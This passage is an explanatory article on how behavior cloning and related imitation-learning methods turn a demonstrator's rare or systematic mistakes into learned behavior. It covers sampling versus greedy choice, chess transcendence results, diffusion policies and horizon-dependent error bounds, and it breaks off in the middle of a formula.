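# How rare demonstrator mistakes become learned behavior in imitation and apprenticeship learning

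## Learning from demonstrations, and what counts as copying a mistake

Imitation learning methods teach a machine a skill by showing it examples, so engineers don't have to write the behavior out as a program. As early as 1988, a Carnegie Mellon project called ALVINN used a small neural network to turn camera images into steering commands, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) describe in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. Imitation learning is appealing because people can show many things they can't easily specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the robot learning survey *Physical AI* (2026). But a recording also includes any errors the person made.

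Suppose an operator steers a household robot through serving tea 1,000 times by remote control, and software records every run. In five of those runs, the operator swings a full kettle of boiling water past the face of someone sitting at the table. The kettle touches nobody and the tea arrives, so the five runs count as successes and stay in the data. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, warns that an action in a home can look plausible and still be physically wrong enough to cause harm. If the robot is then trained on all 1,000 runs, will it learn to swing the kettle past people's faces too?

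The robot could make the dangerous swing in half a percent of its own runs, matching the rate of five in 1,000 in the demonstrations. It could also never make the swing, or make it every time someone sits down.

### States, actions and policies

The operator here is the demonstrator, the person or AI system whose recorded behavior the learner trains on. Theorists often call the demonstrator an "expert", even when they are studying the demonstrator's mistakes. At each moment the robot is in some state (the positions of its arm, the kettle and the people nearby) and takes an action, such as moving the gripper a centimeter to the left. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions recorded during it, and the horizon, H, is the number of decisions in it. If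 serving tea takes 200 decisions, then H = 200, and the makers can store their data as 1,000 trajectories or as 200,000 separate state-action pairs. Santana (2025) describes both formats in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*.

Robots rarely observe the full state. They have camera images and joint readings, and if the camera misses the person at the table, the policy receives the same input before a safe swing as before a dangerous one.

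A policy also doesn't specify how the machine uses the probabilities to choose an action. With sampled action choice, the machine draws an action at random according to the probabilities, so it takes an action with probability 1% about once in every hundred choices. With greedy action choice, it always takes the most probable action, so it never takes the 1% action.

### Three kinds of learner

Behavior cloning learns a policy from pairs of states and actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a supervised learning problem. Engineers choose a model, often a neural network, and a loss, which measures the gap between the model's action and the demonstrator's. They then adjust the model until the loss over the whole dataset is small. Training uses no reward, and nothing marks an action as good or bad, so the model learns from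 the kettle swings in the same way as from everything else the operator did. The trained policy can also reach states that the demonstrator never visited, where its errors compound.

Supervised fine-tuning is behavior cloning applied to text. Engineers take a language model that already writes fluently and train it further on example responses. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next word or word fragment.

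Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same demonstrations but produces a reward function, a formula that scores states and actions by how well they serve the demonstrator's apparent aim. The learner then usually searches for a policy that collects as much of that reward as possible. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. Behavior cloning copies the demonstrator's turns at particular intersections and can fail at an intersection the demonstrator never reached. Inverse reinforcement learning could pick up a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and apply it to new streets. But many reward functions explain the same behavior, so each algorithm needs some further principle for choosing among them. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Apprenticeship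 learning only requires the learner to perform about as well as the demonstrator, whose reward stays unknown. A common method is to find a policy whose average totals of certain features, such as time spent on fast roads, match the demonstrator's.

Offline reinforcement learning also needs rewards in the data. Each record holds a state, an action, the next state and a numerical reward, and the algorithm looks for the policy that would earn the most reward, without running new trials. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends it where trial and error would be expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. In medicine, for example, no clinician would let a half-trained policy experiment on patients, so Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a program that learns from real patients' treatment histories. They write that the whole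 point is to do something different from the recorded behavior, and presumably better. An offline learner can therefore adopt an action that the demonstrator almost never chose, provided the action is in the data's support, meaning that the demonstrator took it more often than some threshold. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also counts behavior cloning as offline reinforcement learning, calling it the simplest method and one that assumes an expert produced the data. It is less confusing to keep the term for methods that maximize a recorded reward.

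The five kettle swings are used differently in each method. Behavior cloning treats them as correct answers. Inverse reinforcement learning treats them as evidence of what the operator cares about, perhaps speed over the comfort of guests. In offline reinforcement learning, their effect depends on the logged reward, and a swing that saved two seconds without hitting anyone may well have scored higher than the careful path.

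### Three measures of rarity

How rare a mistake is depends on what you count it against. Suppose someone sits at the table in only eight of the 1,000 runs, all five dangerous swings happen in those eight, and each swing is one of the 200 decisions in its run.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake rate at that decision | 5 of the 8 times the operator faced it | 62.5% |
| Share of the dataset, by decisions | 5 of 200,000 | 0.0025% |
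| Share of the dataset, by runs | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Absolute count | 5 | 5 |

The mistake rate, usually written p (some theorems use η), is the probability that the demonstrator takes the wrong action at a given decision. The share divides the mistakes by everything in the dataset, most of which has nothing to do with seated guests. The count has no denominator. By share, the swing is close to invisible. By rate, it is what the operator normally does when a person is there. (Eight cases are too few to pin the rate down, of course. The operator's true p might be 40% or 80%.)

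By comparison, an operator who never endangers anyone might have a thumb slip on the controller once in 1,000 decisions, whatever the situation. Over 200,000 decisions, that makes about 200 errors, forty times as many as the kettle swings. The chance of getting through a run of 200 decisions without a slip is 0.999 to the power 200, or 82%, so about 18% of the runs contain at least one. At every decision, the right action still outnumbers the slip by 999 to 1, and the mistake rate is 625 times lower than at the kettle, even though this dataset would rank as the worse of the two by share or count of errors.

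A percentage of bad data means little unless its unit is stated, and papers differ in what they count as a demonstration. In its experiments on noisy teachers, *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) counts each state-action pair as a demonstration. In *Good in Bad (GiB)*, Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026) count a whole run of a household-type task, and they point out that one error in one subtask can undermine the entire run. Their simulated kitchen task has seven subtasks, and its dataset combines 30 runs by an expert with 20 by lay users. If each lay run contained exactly one faulty subtask, 40% of the demonstrations would be bad, but under 6% of the subtasks (20 of 350).

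### Slips and systematic mistakes

A slip here means a random mistake that the demonstrator usually wouldn't repeat in the same situation, such as the thumb slipping on the controller. A systematic mistake is one the demonstrator makes most of the time in a particular kind of situation, such as the kettle swing.

The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorts errors by intention. A slip is a good plan badly executed, while a mistake is a plan that was wrong to begin with. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. One who uses the wrong formula to adjust a drug for a patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake, and will presumably repeat it with the next such patient. This division mostly matches the one between random and systematic errors, but Reason rejects the idea that errors of either kind are random. He cites British studies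 of trains that passed signals at danger, which found that a small number of signals accounted for a large proportion of the incidents. Different drivers made the same error at these places because the signals were badly placed or hard to see, and Reason calls such places error traps.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also holds that human failure is not random, and lists conditions that make it more likely, including distraction, time pressure and poorly designed equipment. It also describes violations, which are deliberate and usually well-meant shortcuts taken to get the job done. These matter a good deal for demonstrations because a demonstrator who takes a shortcut to save time will probably take it every time. The kettle swing may be a shortcut of this kind.

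Inexperience has a similar effect. In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Sena and Howard (2019) attribute much poor teaching to novices who misjudge how and what the robot learns, and who therefore leave situations out or give ambiguous or unsuccessful examples. Such a misunderstanding can affect every demonstration a person records. Sojib and colleagues also cite fatigue, which would raise the mistake rate towards the end of a long session. The assumption that mistakes have the same small probability in every situation is therefore convenient for theorems but only roughly true of people.

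The demonstrator may itself be a program, such as the scripted controllers and previously trained policies that Santana mentions. A deterministic program takes one fixed action in each state, so its mistake rate in any given state is either 0 or 100%. It never slips, but it repeats any mistake whenever that state recurs. Other programs deliberately choose some actions at random. Under a common exploration scheme that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the program usually takes the action it currently rates best but, with a small fixed probability, picks one uniformly at random. Mistakes among those random picks are pure slips. A language model that samples its words falls in between, with error probabilities that depend heavily on the prompt.

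The number of demonstrators also matters. If fifty people record the tea task, their personal quirks partly cancel out, leaving the error traps they share. But if one AI system records all 1,000 runs, its quirks don't cancel out, and another 1,000 runs from it will repeat its systematic mistakes at the same rate.

Much work on imperfect data assumes, in some form, that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. Sojib and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It holds for the tea data as a whole, where the ratio is 995 to 5. But at the one decision that could scald somebody, most of the actions are bad, so a method that treats disagreement with the majority as a sign of error could flag the three careful swings.

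### What can become of a mistake

Adoption means that the learner takes the mistaken action. Any claim of adoption should state how often this happens, because a robot that makes the mistake once in a thousand decisions and one that makes it every time have both adopted it in some sense.

The mistake may disappear if the robot chooses greedily. A policy that has learned the thumb-slipping operator's frequencies perfectly gives the intended action a probability of 99.9%, so the robot takes that action every time and never reproduces the slip.

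The learner may instead copy the mistake at the demonstrator's rate. When the same policy samples its actions, it slips once in 1,000 decisions, as the operator did, and about 18% of the robot's runs contain a slip. This counts as success if the goal is to match the demonstrator's behavior faithfully.

Amplification means that the learner errs more often than the demonstrator. A greedy policy, which always takes the most probable action, is enough to cause it. In the kettle example, the swing has a 62.5% probability when someone sits at the table, so a greedy policy makes it every time. Amplification can also have other causes, such as a recorded reward that happens to favor the dangerous action.

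KL divergence measures such departures, in nats, by comparing two probability distributions. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's for each action, averaged using the first distribution's probabilities. Osa and colleagues stress that it is not symmetric. In the kettle example, the divergence from the greedy robot to the operator at that decision is ln(1/0.625), about 0.47 nats. The divergence from the operator to the robot is infinite, because the robot gives zero probability to a careful path that the operator took three times in eight. A learner that copies the demonstrator's rates exactly, including the rates of mistakes, has a divergence of zero in both directions.

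Lastly, the mistake may appear only in certain contexts. It can also be amplified in those contexts, as when the robot pours tea flawlessly in an empty kitchen but swings the kettle whenever a guest sits down. In some systems, the context also includes demonstrations supplied at the moment of use. *JEDI* (2026) presents a method for robots to imitate such demonstrations without retraining, and warns that the policy will also follow wrong or harmful ones. For a robot like that, a single bad demonstration may matter more than how often the same mistake appears in its training data.

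Mistakes tied to a context are also easy to miss in testing. Seated guests appear in 0.8% of the tea runs. If the makers test the finished robot 100 times under the same mix of conditions, there is a 45% chance that no trial includes a seated guest, in which case the robot passes with a perfect score.

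## How behavior cloning turns a mistake rate into a learned probability

The simplest behavior cloner keeps a table with one row for each state and learns every row separately. Suppose the demonstrator faced one particular state n times and made the mistake on k of those visits. The clone, as engineers call the trained policy, gives the mistake some probability q in that row, and training has to choose q. For a choice among distinct actions the usual loss is cross-entropy, which adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to each recorded action:

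loss = −k ln q − (n − k) ln(1 − q)

A q of zero makes the loss infinite if the data contain even one mistake, and a q close to one makes the loss on the n − k correct records very large. The loss is smallest where its derivative, −k/q + (n − k)/(1 − q), equals zero, which is at q = k/n. The clone's probability of making the mistake is therefore the fraction of recorded visits on which the demonstrator made it.

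If the demonstrator errs with probability p on each visit, the number of mistakes k in n visits averages np, so the clone's learned mistake rate k/n averages p for any n. Collecting more data of the same quality brings k/n closer to p, with a typical deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), but doesn't lower the clone's expected mistake rate.

For this learner, only the mistake rate at each state matters. The operator swung the kettle past a seated guest in five of eight runs, so the clone does the same with probability k/n = 5/8. Another 100,000 runs in an empty kitchen would cut the swing's share of the dataset about a hundredfold, but the clone would be just as likely to swing the kettle past a seated guest.

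### One visit or a thousand

If the demonstrator slips in a state with probability p = 1% and visits it 1,000 times, the data contain about ten mistakes, give or take three, and the clone errs there about 1% of the time. If the demonstrator visits the state only once, k/n must be 0 or 1. There is a 99% chance that the clone never makes the mistake in that state. There is a 1% chance that the demonstrator slipped on that visit, in which case the clone makes the mistake every time because its row contains no other action.

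The average is 1% either way, but the failures look quite different. Over an episode of 100 decisions, a 1% mistake rate gives a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, of at least one mistake. A clone trained on heavily visited states runs that risk afresh in every episode, so a tester would notice within a few runs. Now suppose the episode always passes through the same 100 states and the makers recorded it only once. There is a 63% chance that the recording contains a mistake, in which case the clone repeats it at the same step in every episode, and a 37% chance that the clone never errs at all. (The arithmetic assumes that a mistake doesn't carry the machine into states missing from the table. Bounds that depend on the horizon drop that assumption.)

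### Sampled and greedy choice

The clone has sampled its actions so far, but a greedy clone takes the action with the largest count in the row. With three visits, it adopts the mistake only if the demonstrator made it at least twice. If the demonstrator makes the mistake 1% of the time, the probability of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With one visit, the probability is still 1%. It is also 1% with two visits if the clone breaks ties at random, because a mistake made once then has an even chance of being chosen.

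| Visits to the state | Chance that a greedy clone adopts a 1% slip | Chance that it adopts a 60% systematic mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 68% |
| 101 | effectively 0 | 98% |

More data makes a greedy clone less likely to make the 1% slip and more likely to make the 60% systematic mistake, which it makes 100% of the time with enough visits. A clone that samples its actions would average 1% and 60% in every row of the table.

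A clone that samples its actions therefore repeats any mistake in the data at the same frequency, however rare. A greedy clone, which always takes the most probable action, repeats a mistake only if it was the demonstrator's most common action, which can be true at well below 50%. For example, an operator might make a dangerous move 30% of the time and otherwise pick evenly among four safe routes. Each safe route then has a probability of 17.5%, so the greedy clone makes the dangerous move every time, even though the operator acted safely in 70% of cases. If a developer had recorded the four routes as a single action, "go around", the greedy clone would never make the dangerous move.

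Most language models choose words by a rule between ordinary sampling and greedy choice, controlled by a setting called temperature, τ. The rule usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and as τ approaches 0 it becomes greedy choice. At τ = 0.5, a mistake with a probability of 1% falls to about 0.01%, while one with a probability of 60% rises to 69%.

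Always taking the most probable action can cause repetition. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) traces endless repetition in reasoning models partly to small errors at a branching point. A student model that slightly overrates one or two branches will keep returning to them if it always picks the option it rates highest. In one synthetic task with small learning errors, sampling at temperature 1 brought the student's responses to nearly the same length as the teacher's (29.56 against 29.92). In a harder task with larger errors, the student's responses at the same temperature were still 2.74 times as long as the teacher's.

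### Chess players and the majority vote

Greedy choice can also make a clone better than everyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Transcendence*, which also presents its theory and best-known test. A clone transcends its demonstrators if it earns more reward on average than the best of them. In the paper's model, a randomly chosen expert labels each situation and the learner has unlimited data, so the clone's probabilities equal the average of the experts' probabilities. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities. A clone that samples from them at temperature 1 therefore earns the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's reward.

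Lowering the temperature moves probability towards the action with the most support across experts, which amounts to a plurality vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that the clone beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the fully greedy clone does.

The single-demonstrator theorem assumes that the expert acts optimally, except that with probability ρ it picks an action uniformly at random. A greedy clone, which always picks the expert's most probable action, then recovers the optimal policy for any ρ below 1. For example, with ten possible actions, one of them right, and ρ = 90%, the expert takes the right action 19% of the time and each wrong action 9% of the time. The greedy clone therefore always picks the right action, even though the expert is wrong 81% of the time.

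Another theorem covers several experts who are each perfect in one domain and act at random elsewhere. The random votes spread out evenly, so the specialist's answer gets the most votes. Even a habitual error can be outvoted if others don't share it. If one player errs to the left 55% of the time, another errs to the right 55% of the time, and both otherwise make the correct move, then the correct move makes up 45% of their pooled moves and each error makes up 27.5%.

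To test this, the team trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on human chess games from a Lichess database of about a billion games played between January and October 2023. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models predicted the next character in the text of a game, and their input didn't include the board position, a list of legal moves or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its lower levels. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

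At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At temperature 1, they didn't outperform the best players in their training data, as the theory predicts. The advantage came from a small number of positions. Across games by the 1000-capped model, low temperature raised Stockfish's average estimate of the chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40%, but in some positions the gain exceeded five percentage points. Zhang and colleagues describe weak players as playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and a vote among many of them removes the blunders that only a few would make.

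The model capped at 1500 did not transcend, which the team attributes to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with added noise, but that a 1500 player isn't a noisy 2000 player, so the remaining errors are ones that many people share. In positions with more than 100 recorded moves, they found that human moves varied less in the datasets with higher caps. This fits their explanation, but the evidence comes from three models, only one of which failed to transcend. Both successful models reached ratings of only about 1500, so the network's small size or its lack of direct access to the board might have prevented it from playing much better than that, however diverse the data.

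An earlier chess project had noticed the effect. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported that nine clones, each trained on players at a different level, all played above their training level. They compared playing one to facing "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose idiosyncratic mistakes average out. Yet when a human made a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen to be captured, Maia predicted that exact blunder more than 25% of the time, evidently because many bad moves tempt enough players to be the most common choice.

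The clearest follow-up to the chess work is *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses a set of facts about a fictional world. The researchers gave each simulated expert a mixture of true and false beliefs about that world, then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, but stayed near 20% when sampled at temperature 1. The result depends on the researchers having generated each expert's false beliefs independently and at random, so that the experts rarely gave the same wrong answer.

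Real people do share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out, and voting then stops helping. They found that this problem is partly avoided if people write mostly about what they know, because the true answer can then dominate the text even when most of the population believes something false. In simulations where each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, models trained on enough such experts came close to perfect accuracy, and accuracy fell as the experts wrote more outside their subjects. Most of the people who would have made the mistake never visited the state, so they aren't counted in k/n.

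Results from another chess model suggest that greedy choice makes a clone stronger, but only modestly. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes a clone called ALLIE, trained on 91 million games with the players' ratings as an input. When ALLIE sampled its moves with the rating set to its opponent's, it performed at 1134 against players rated around 1100, very close to what a faithful copy would achieve. A greedy version performed at 1799 against such players, but its rating input was also set to 2500, so the comparison mixes two changes. Against 2500-rated opponents, the two versions had roughly the same rating input, and the greedy one performed at 2260 and the sampled one at 2136, a gain of 124 points. Neither reached 2500. A clone also makes prediction errors of its own, which no temperature setting removes.

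Whether a mistake looks like a rare slip or a systematic error also depends on what the clone can observe. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) trained a human-like chess model on 6.1 billion positions. Adding the last 20 moves and the players' clocks to its inputs raised its accuracy at predicting human moves by 7.62 percentage points over a version that saw only the board. Blunders become more common under time pressure, so a move that looks like a rare slip from the board alone may be what most players do with five seconds left. A greedy clone with clock times in its inputs could then adopt a blunder that a board-only clone would have avoided because another move is more common across all clock times.

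### Averaging and mode-keeping losses

A robot arm's actions are continuous quantities such as distances and angles. The traditional loss for such actions is squared error, the squared distance between the clone's action and the recorded one. The mean of a set of numbers minimizes the total squared distance to them, so a clone trained with this loss learns one action for each situation, the average of what the demonstrator did there.

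Suppose the operator normally carries the kettle 60 centimeters from people's faces, but 5 centimeters away in the dangerous swings. If the swings make up 1% of the data for that situation, the clone carries the kettle at the weighted average, 59.45 centimeters, in every run. The mistake brings the kettle slightly closer every time instead of very close 1% of the time. At the 62.5% rate, the clone carries it at about 26 centimeters, a distance the operator never used.

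The average can be worse than any action in the data. If an operator passes a guest on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a clone trained on squared error learns to head straight into the guest. *Physical AI* treats this averaging of distinct strategies as a separate error from a poor fit to the recorded actions. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a study of cloned driving, adds that a network trained on squared error may instead collapse onto one dominant choice. Some engineers use absolute error, which the median minimizes. For a single quantity, this works like greedy choice between two actions, so the clone never makes the 1% swing and always makes the 62.5% swing.

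Other policies can represent several distinct actions for the same observation. A mixture policy represents them as weighted bell curves, and a well-fitted mixture gives a rare action its own curve with a correspondingly small weight. Statisticians call each cluster of likely actions a mode. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an action remains, so different starting noise can lead to different modes. In principle, the probability of the mistake is then k/n again. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, use an existing theorem that a policy that exactly minimizes the training loss reproduces the actions recorded at each observation with equal probability. If the demonstrator recorded 100 actions at exactly the same observation and one was a slip, the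 ideal diffusion policy slips 1% of the time there. Tang, He and colleagues (2026), in *AWLS*, accordingly warn that standard cloning reproduces hesitant, roundabout behavior as faithfully as efficient behavior.

Real diffusion policies can fall well short of this ideal. In a standard test called Push-T, a robot rotates a T-shaped block by pushing it either clockwise or counterclockwise. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten policies on balanced data, pairing every demonstration in each training batch with its mirror image. Each policy strongly favored one direction, using it in 97.6% of runs on average, and eight never used the other in 50 trials. The favored direction varied with the random seed. When the team computed the noise-removal step directly from the demonstrations, without a network, the policy produced both directions about equally, so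 they attribute the imbalance to what the network learned rather than to diffusion itself.

If one of the two directions in that test had been a mistake, the demonstrator would have made it half the time, and the clone would have made it almost always or almost never, depending on the seed. The same team's remedy, which matches noise to similar actions during training, raised the less common direction's share by a factor of 6 to 14.6 across three simulated tasks. It uses no labels, so it would presumably restore rare errors along with rare skills.

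The choice of loss may matter less in practice than this suggests, because real robot data rarely contain two different actions for the same observation. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared squared-error policies with flow policies, which are close relatives of diffusion policies, on 28 common benchmarks. With the same network designs, the two performed about equally well on most tasks. In situations picked to be ambiguous, the flow policies' actions formed a single cluster each time, not separate modes. Replacing a flow policy's sampled action with the mean of 64 samples lowered success only slightly, from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task. Both kinds of policy had learned to switch sharply from one action to another between nearby observations. For most robot datasets, then, the relevant case is the state that the demonstrator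 visited once.

### How neural networks share evidence between states

A network uses the same parameters to produce actions for all states, so training on one state changes its output in similar ones. Recorded slips are therefore not all permanent, as they would be in a table that stored each state separately. Chess models depend on this sharing because most positions in real games occur only once, according to University of Toronto CSSLab (2020), the group that hosts Maia. In the *Transcendence* data, most midgame positions after move 16 were unique. A unique position has only one recorded move, so no other move from that position can outweigh a mistake. The models still improved at low temperature, which suggests that they were combining evidence from similar positions.

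The clone works roughly like a weighted vote, though this doesn't describe any network exactly. Its probability of making the mistake in a new state is the total weight of similar recorded states where the demonstrator made it, divided by the total weight of all similar recorded states. This is k/n again, except that n now counts a neighborhood of similar states, and training determines how large that neighborhood is.

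A wide neighborhood dilutes slips. If one slip sits among 50 similar states with equal weight and the demonstrator acted correctly in the other 49, the slip gets a probability of 2%, and greedy choice never selects it. Pooling can also dilute a systematic mistake. If the network couldn't distinguish a kitchen with a seated guest from an empty one, it would average the five dangerous swings over all 1,000 runs and give the swing a probability of 0.5%. That failure would happen to help here, but it would also dilute correct responses that demonstrators rarely needed, such as stopping when a child runs in, because the loss doesn't distinguish rare errors from rare precautions.

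When a policy copies from a narrow neighborhood of training examples, a slip in one of them can spread to similar situations. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot trained to pick up a cup from 30 demonstrations, one for each of 30 cup positions. When the cup was placed between those positions, the robot replayed one of the nearby recorded movements almost exactly, rather than blending several. It did much the same when the cameras showed a picture of a cat or a dog, usually replaying the same one or two recordings. The researchers conclude that such policies work essentially as lookup tables, matching the current image to the closest training image and replaying the action that went with it.

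Their demonstrations were sound, but if the operator had fumbled one of the 30, the robot would probably repeat the fumble whenever the cup stood closest to its position in that demonstration. With cups placed evenly over the table, the robot would fumble in about one trial in 30, the same average rate as in the data, but all of the failures would be in one patch of the table. If the fumbled recording were a fallback, the robot might also replay it in scenes unrelated to cups.

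The amount of data helps determine which of the two outcomes occurs. Chew Chia and colleagues trained diffusion policies on an artificial task with four equally good modes. With 1,000 observations and one recorded action at each, the policy memorized a single mode per observation. Drawing 100 samples instead of ten revealed almost no other modes, and the policy still committed to a single action between training observations. A slip in that dataset would have become the policy's only behavior near the observation where it was recorded. When the team kept the total at 1,000 but recorded 100 actions at each of ten observations, the policy recovered all four modes at those observations in nearly equal proportions. With 100,000 observations, one recorded action at each was enough, because the policy combined evidence from neighboring records instead of replaying individual ones. A lone slip would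 then have been only one of many records influencing the policy's behavior.

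## How many demonstrations are needed when the demonstrator errs

A clone that learns from a table of states does well as long as it stays in states the demonstrator visited. One wrong action can take it to a state the demonstrator never visited, so the number of demonstrations it needs may depend on the horizon H as well as the mistake rate. Most of the theory assumes that the demonstrator's actions are always correct. Researchers have recently studied how much more data a learner needs to avoid copying the demonstrator's mistakes.

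### When the demonstrator sets the standard

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the classic argument about long episodes in 2010. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, and the clone departs from it with probability ε at each decision, so ε is the clone's error rate, not the demonstrator's. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues retell the argument informally in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). The clone makes its first error at decision t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If each of the episode's H decisions is worth one point and the clone earns nothing from its first error onward, it loses H − t + 1 points. Summing over t gives an expected loss on the order of H²ε, capped at H.

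In the 200-decision tea task, a clone that errs once in 1,000 decisions would lose about 19 of the 200 points on average. It would lose only 0.2 points if an error had no effect on later decisions. Doubling the episode to 400 decisions would nearly quadruple the average loss, to about 71 points.

The loss compounds because the clone trains on states the demonstrator reaches but acts in states its own actions lead to. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects data to close this gap. The learner runs its current policy, the demonstrator labels each visited state with the action it would have taken, and the learner retrains on these labels. DAgger's loss grows with μH instead of H², where μ is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. μ is small if the demonstrator can always recover with little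 loss.

Rajaraman and colleagues asked how much data any method would need. For a task with |S| distinct states, H decisions per run and N recorded runs, they prove that cloning a deterministic demonstrator loses at most on the order of |S|H²/N points. The |S|/N part comes from states missing from the data. If the demonstrator reaches a state at a given step with probability d, that state adds at most d(1 − d)^N to the chance of reaching an unrecorded state. This product is largest when d is about 1/N, so states that come up about once in N runs add the most. The recordings usually include more common states, and the clone seldom reaches much rarer ones. With 100 states and 200 decisions per run, reducing the bound to 20 points, a tenth of the maximum, takes about 200,000 runs (ignoring the constant factor).

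In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it can query the demonstrator during its own runs. In a state for which it has no data, the learner can't predict what the demonstrator would do or where each action leads. A learner that already has information about where actions lead, perhaps from an accurate simulator, can reduce the loss to the order of |S|H^(3/2)/N.

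The same bound holds, up to a factor of log N, for a demonstrator who may take different actions in the same state. The learner in that proof uses the k/n estimate in every recorded state, so it copies slips at the demonstrator's rate. Its expected loss comes entirely from runs that reach unrecorded states. The copied slips do not add to this loss, because the demonstrator makes them too.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the explicit dependence on H can disappear. Their learner chooses from a finite collection Π of candidate policies, which must include the demonstrator's own, and minimizes the log loss (the cross-entropy loss, summed over the decisions in each run). R is the largest total reward an episode can yield. For a deterministic demonstrator and n recorded runs, the clone's loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

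8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 2,800 runs are enough to keep the loss under 5% of R, whether an episode has 100 decisions or 100,000.

The proof compares whole runs instead of single decisions. It has the clone and the demonstrator both choose an action at every step, while only one of them controls the robot. The run is the same up to their first disagreement whichever of them is in control, so the chance that they disagree at least once is also the same. Switching from the demonstrator's states to the clone's therefore adds no further loss, and a run with a disagreement can lose at most R.

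This is consistent with the older H² results. If every decision earns a point, R equals H. If the policy also has a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to H, and the two factors together give H². Neural networks normally use the same parameters at every step, which avoids the second factor. Foster and colleagues prove that, in that case, questioning the demonstrator during the learner's own runs brings no general improvement. They also trained clones on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game with episodes of different lengths, and the loss as a share of the possible reward did not grow with the horizon.

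The result is fairly sensitive to its assumptions. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that cloning got worse with the horizon in tasks where the learner sees only part of the state, and suggests that a mismatch between the learner's policies and the demonstrator's may matter more than a shortage of data. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives a bound that is quadratic in the horizon for continuous actions rounded to a fixed set of values. The choice of distance also matters. Foster and colleagues use Hellinger distance, and *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) proves that the estimation error must grow linearly with the horizon if KL divergence is used instead.

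None of these theorems requires a good demonstrator. Ross and Bagnell's argument assumes a deterministic one, Rajaraman's and Foster's teams also allow random choices, and Foster and colleagues state explicitly that the demonstrator need not be optimal. The theorems measure the clone's loss relative to the demonstrator, so a robot that copies the kettle swing at the operator's own rate has a loss of zero. With more runs, the clone still approaches the demonstrator's behavior, slips included, but it does so more slowly. A demonstrator who slips is random rather than deterministic, and the guarantee then generally improves with 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

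### Judging the learner against the clean policy

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, changed the standard. They suppose that behind the demonstrator's behavior there is a clean policy π*. At each decision the demonstrator follows π* with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution ν:

π*_η = (1 − η)π* + ην

The learner trains on recordings of this noisy demonstrator but has to match π*. The model suits slips better than systematic mistakes because η is the same in every state. A clean policy that never swings the kettle could produce a 62.5% swing rate only if η were at least 62.5% in every state.

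In the easiest case, the learner knows both η and ν. It adds the same noise to every candidate policy and picks the candidate whose noisy version best explains the recordings. Foster's theorem then applies to the noisy versions, so the learner's noisy runs come to resemble the demonstrator's at a rate that doesn't depend on H. But two policies can be nearly indistinguishable with noise and still behave quite differently without it.

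The Hellinger distance D between two distributions P and Q over runs is 1 − Σ√(P(x)Q(x)), with the sum taken over all possible runs x. (This is the squared form, which both teams use.) It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no run in common. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the distance between the learner's clean runs and those of π* is, up to a constant factor, at most

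(1 + ηκ) · (1 − η)^−(H+2) · ln(|Π|/δ)/n

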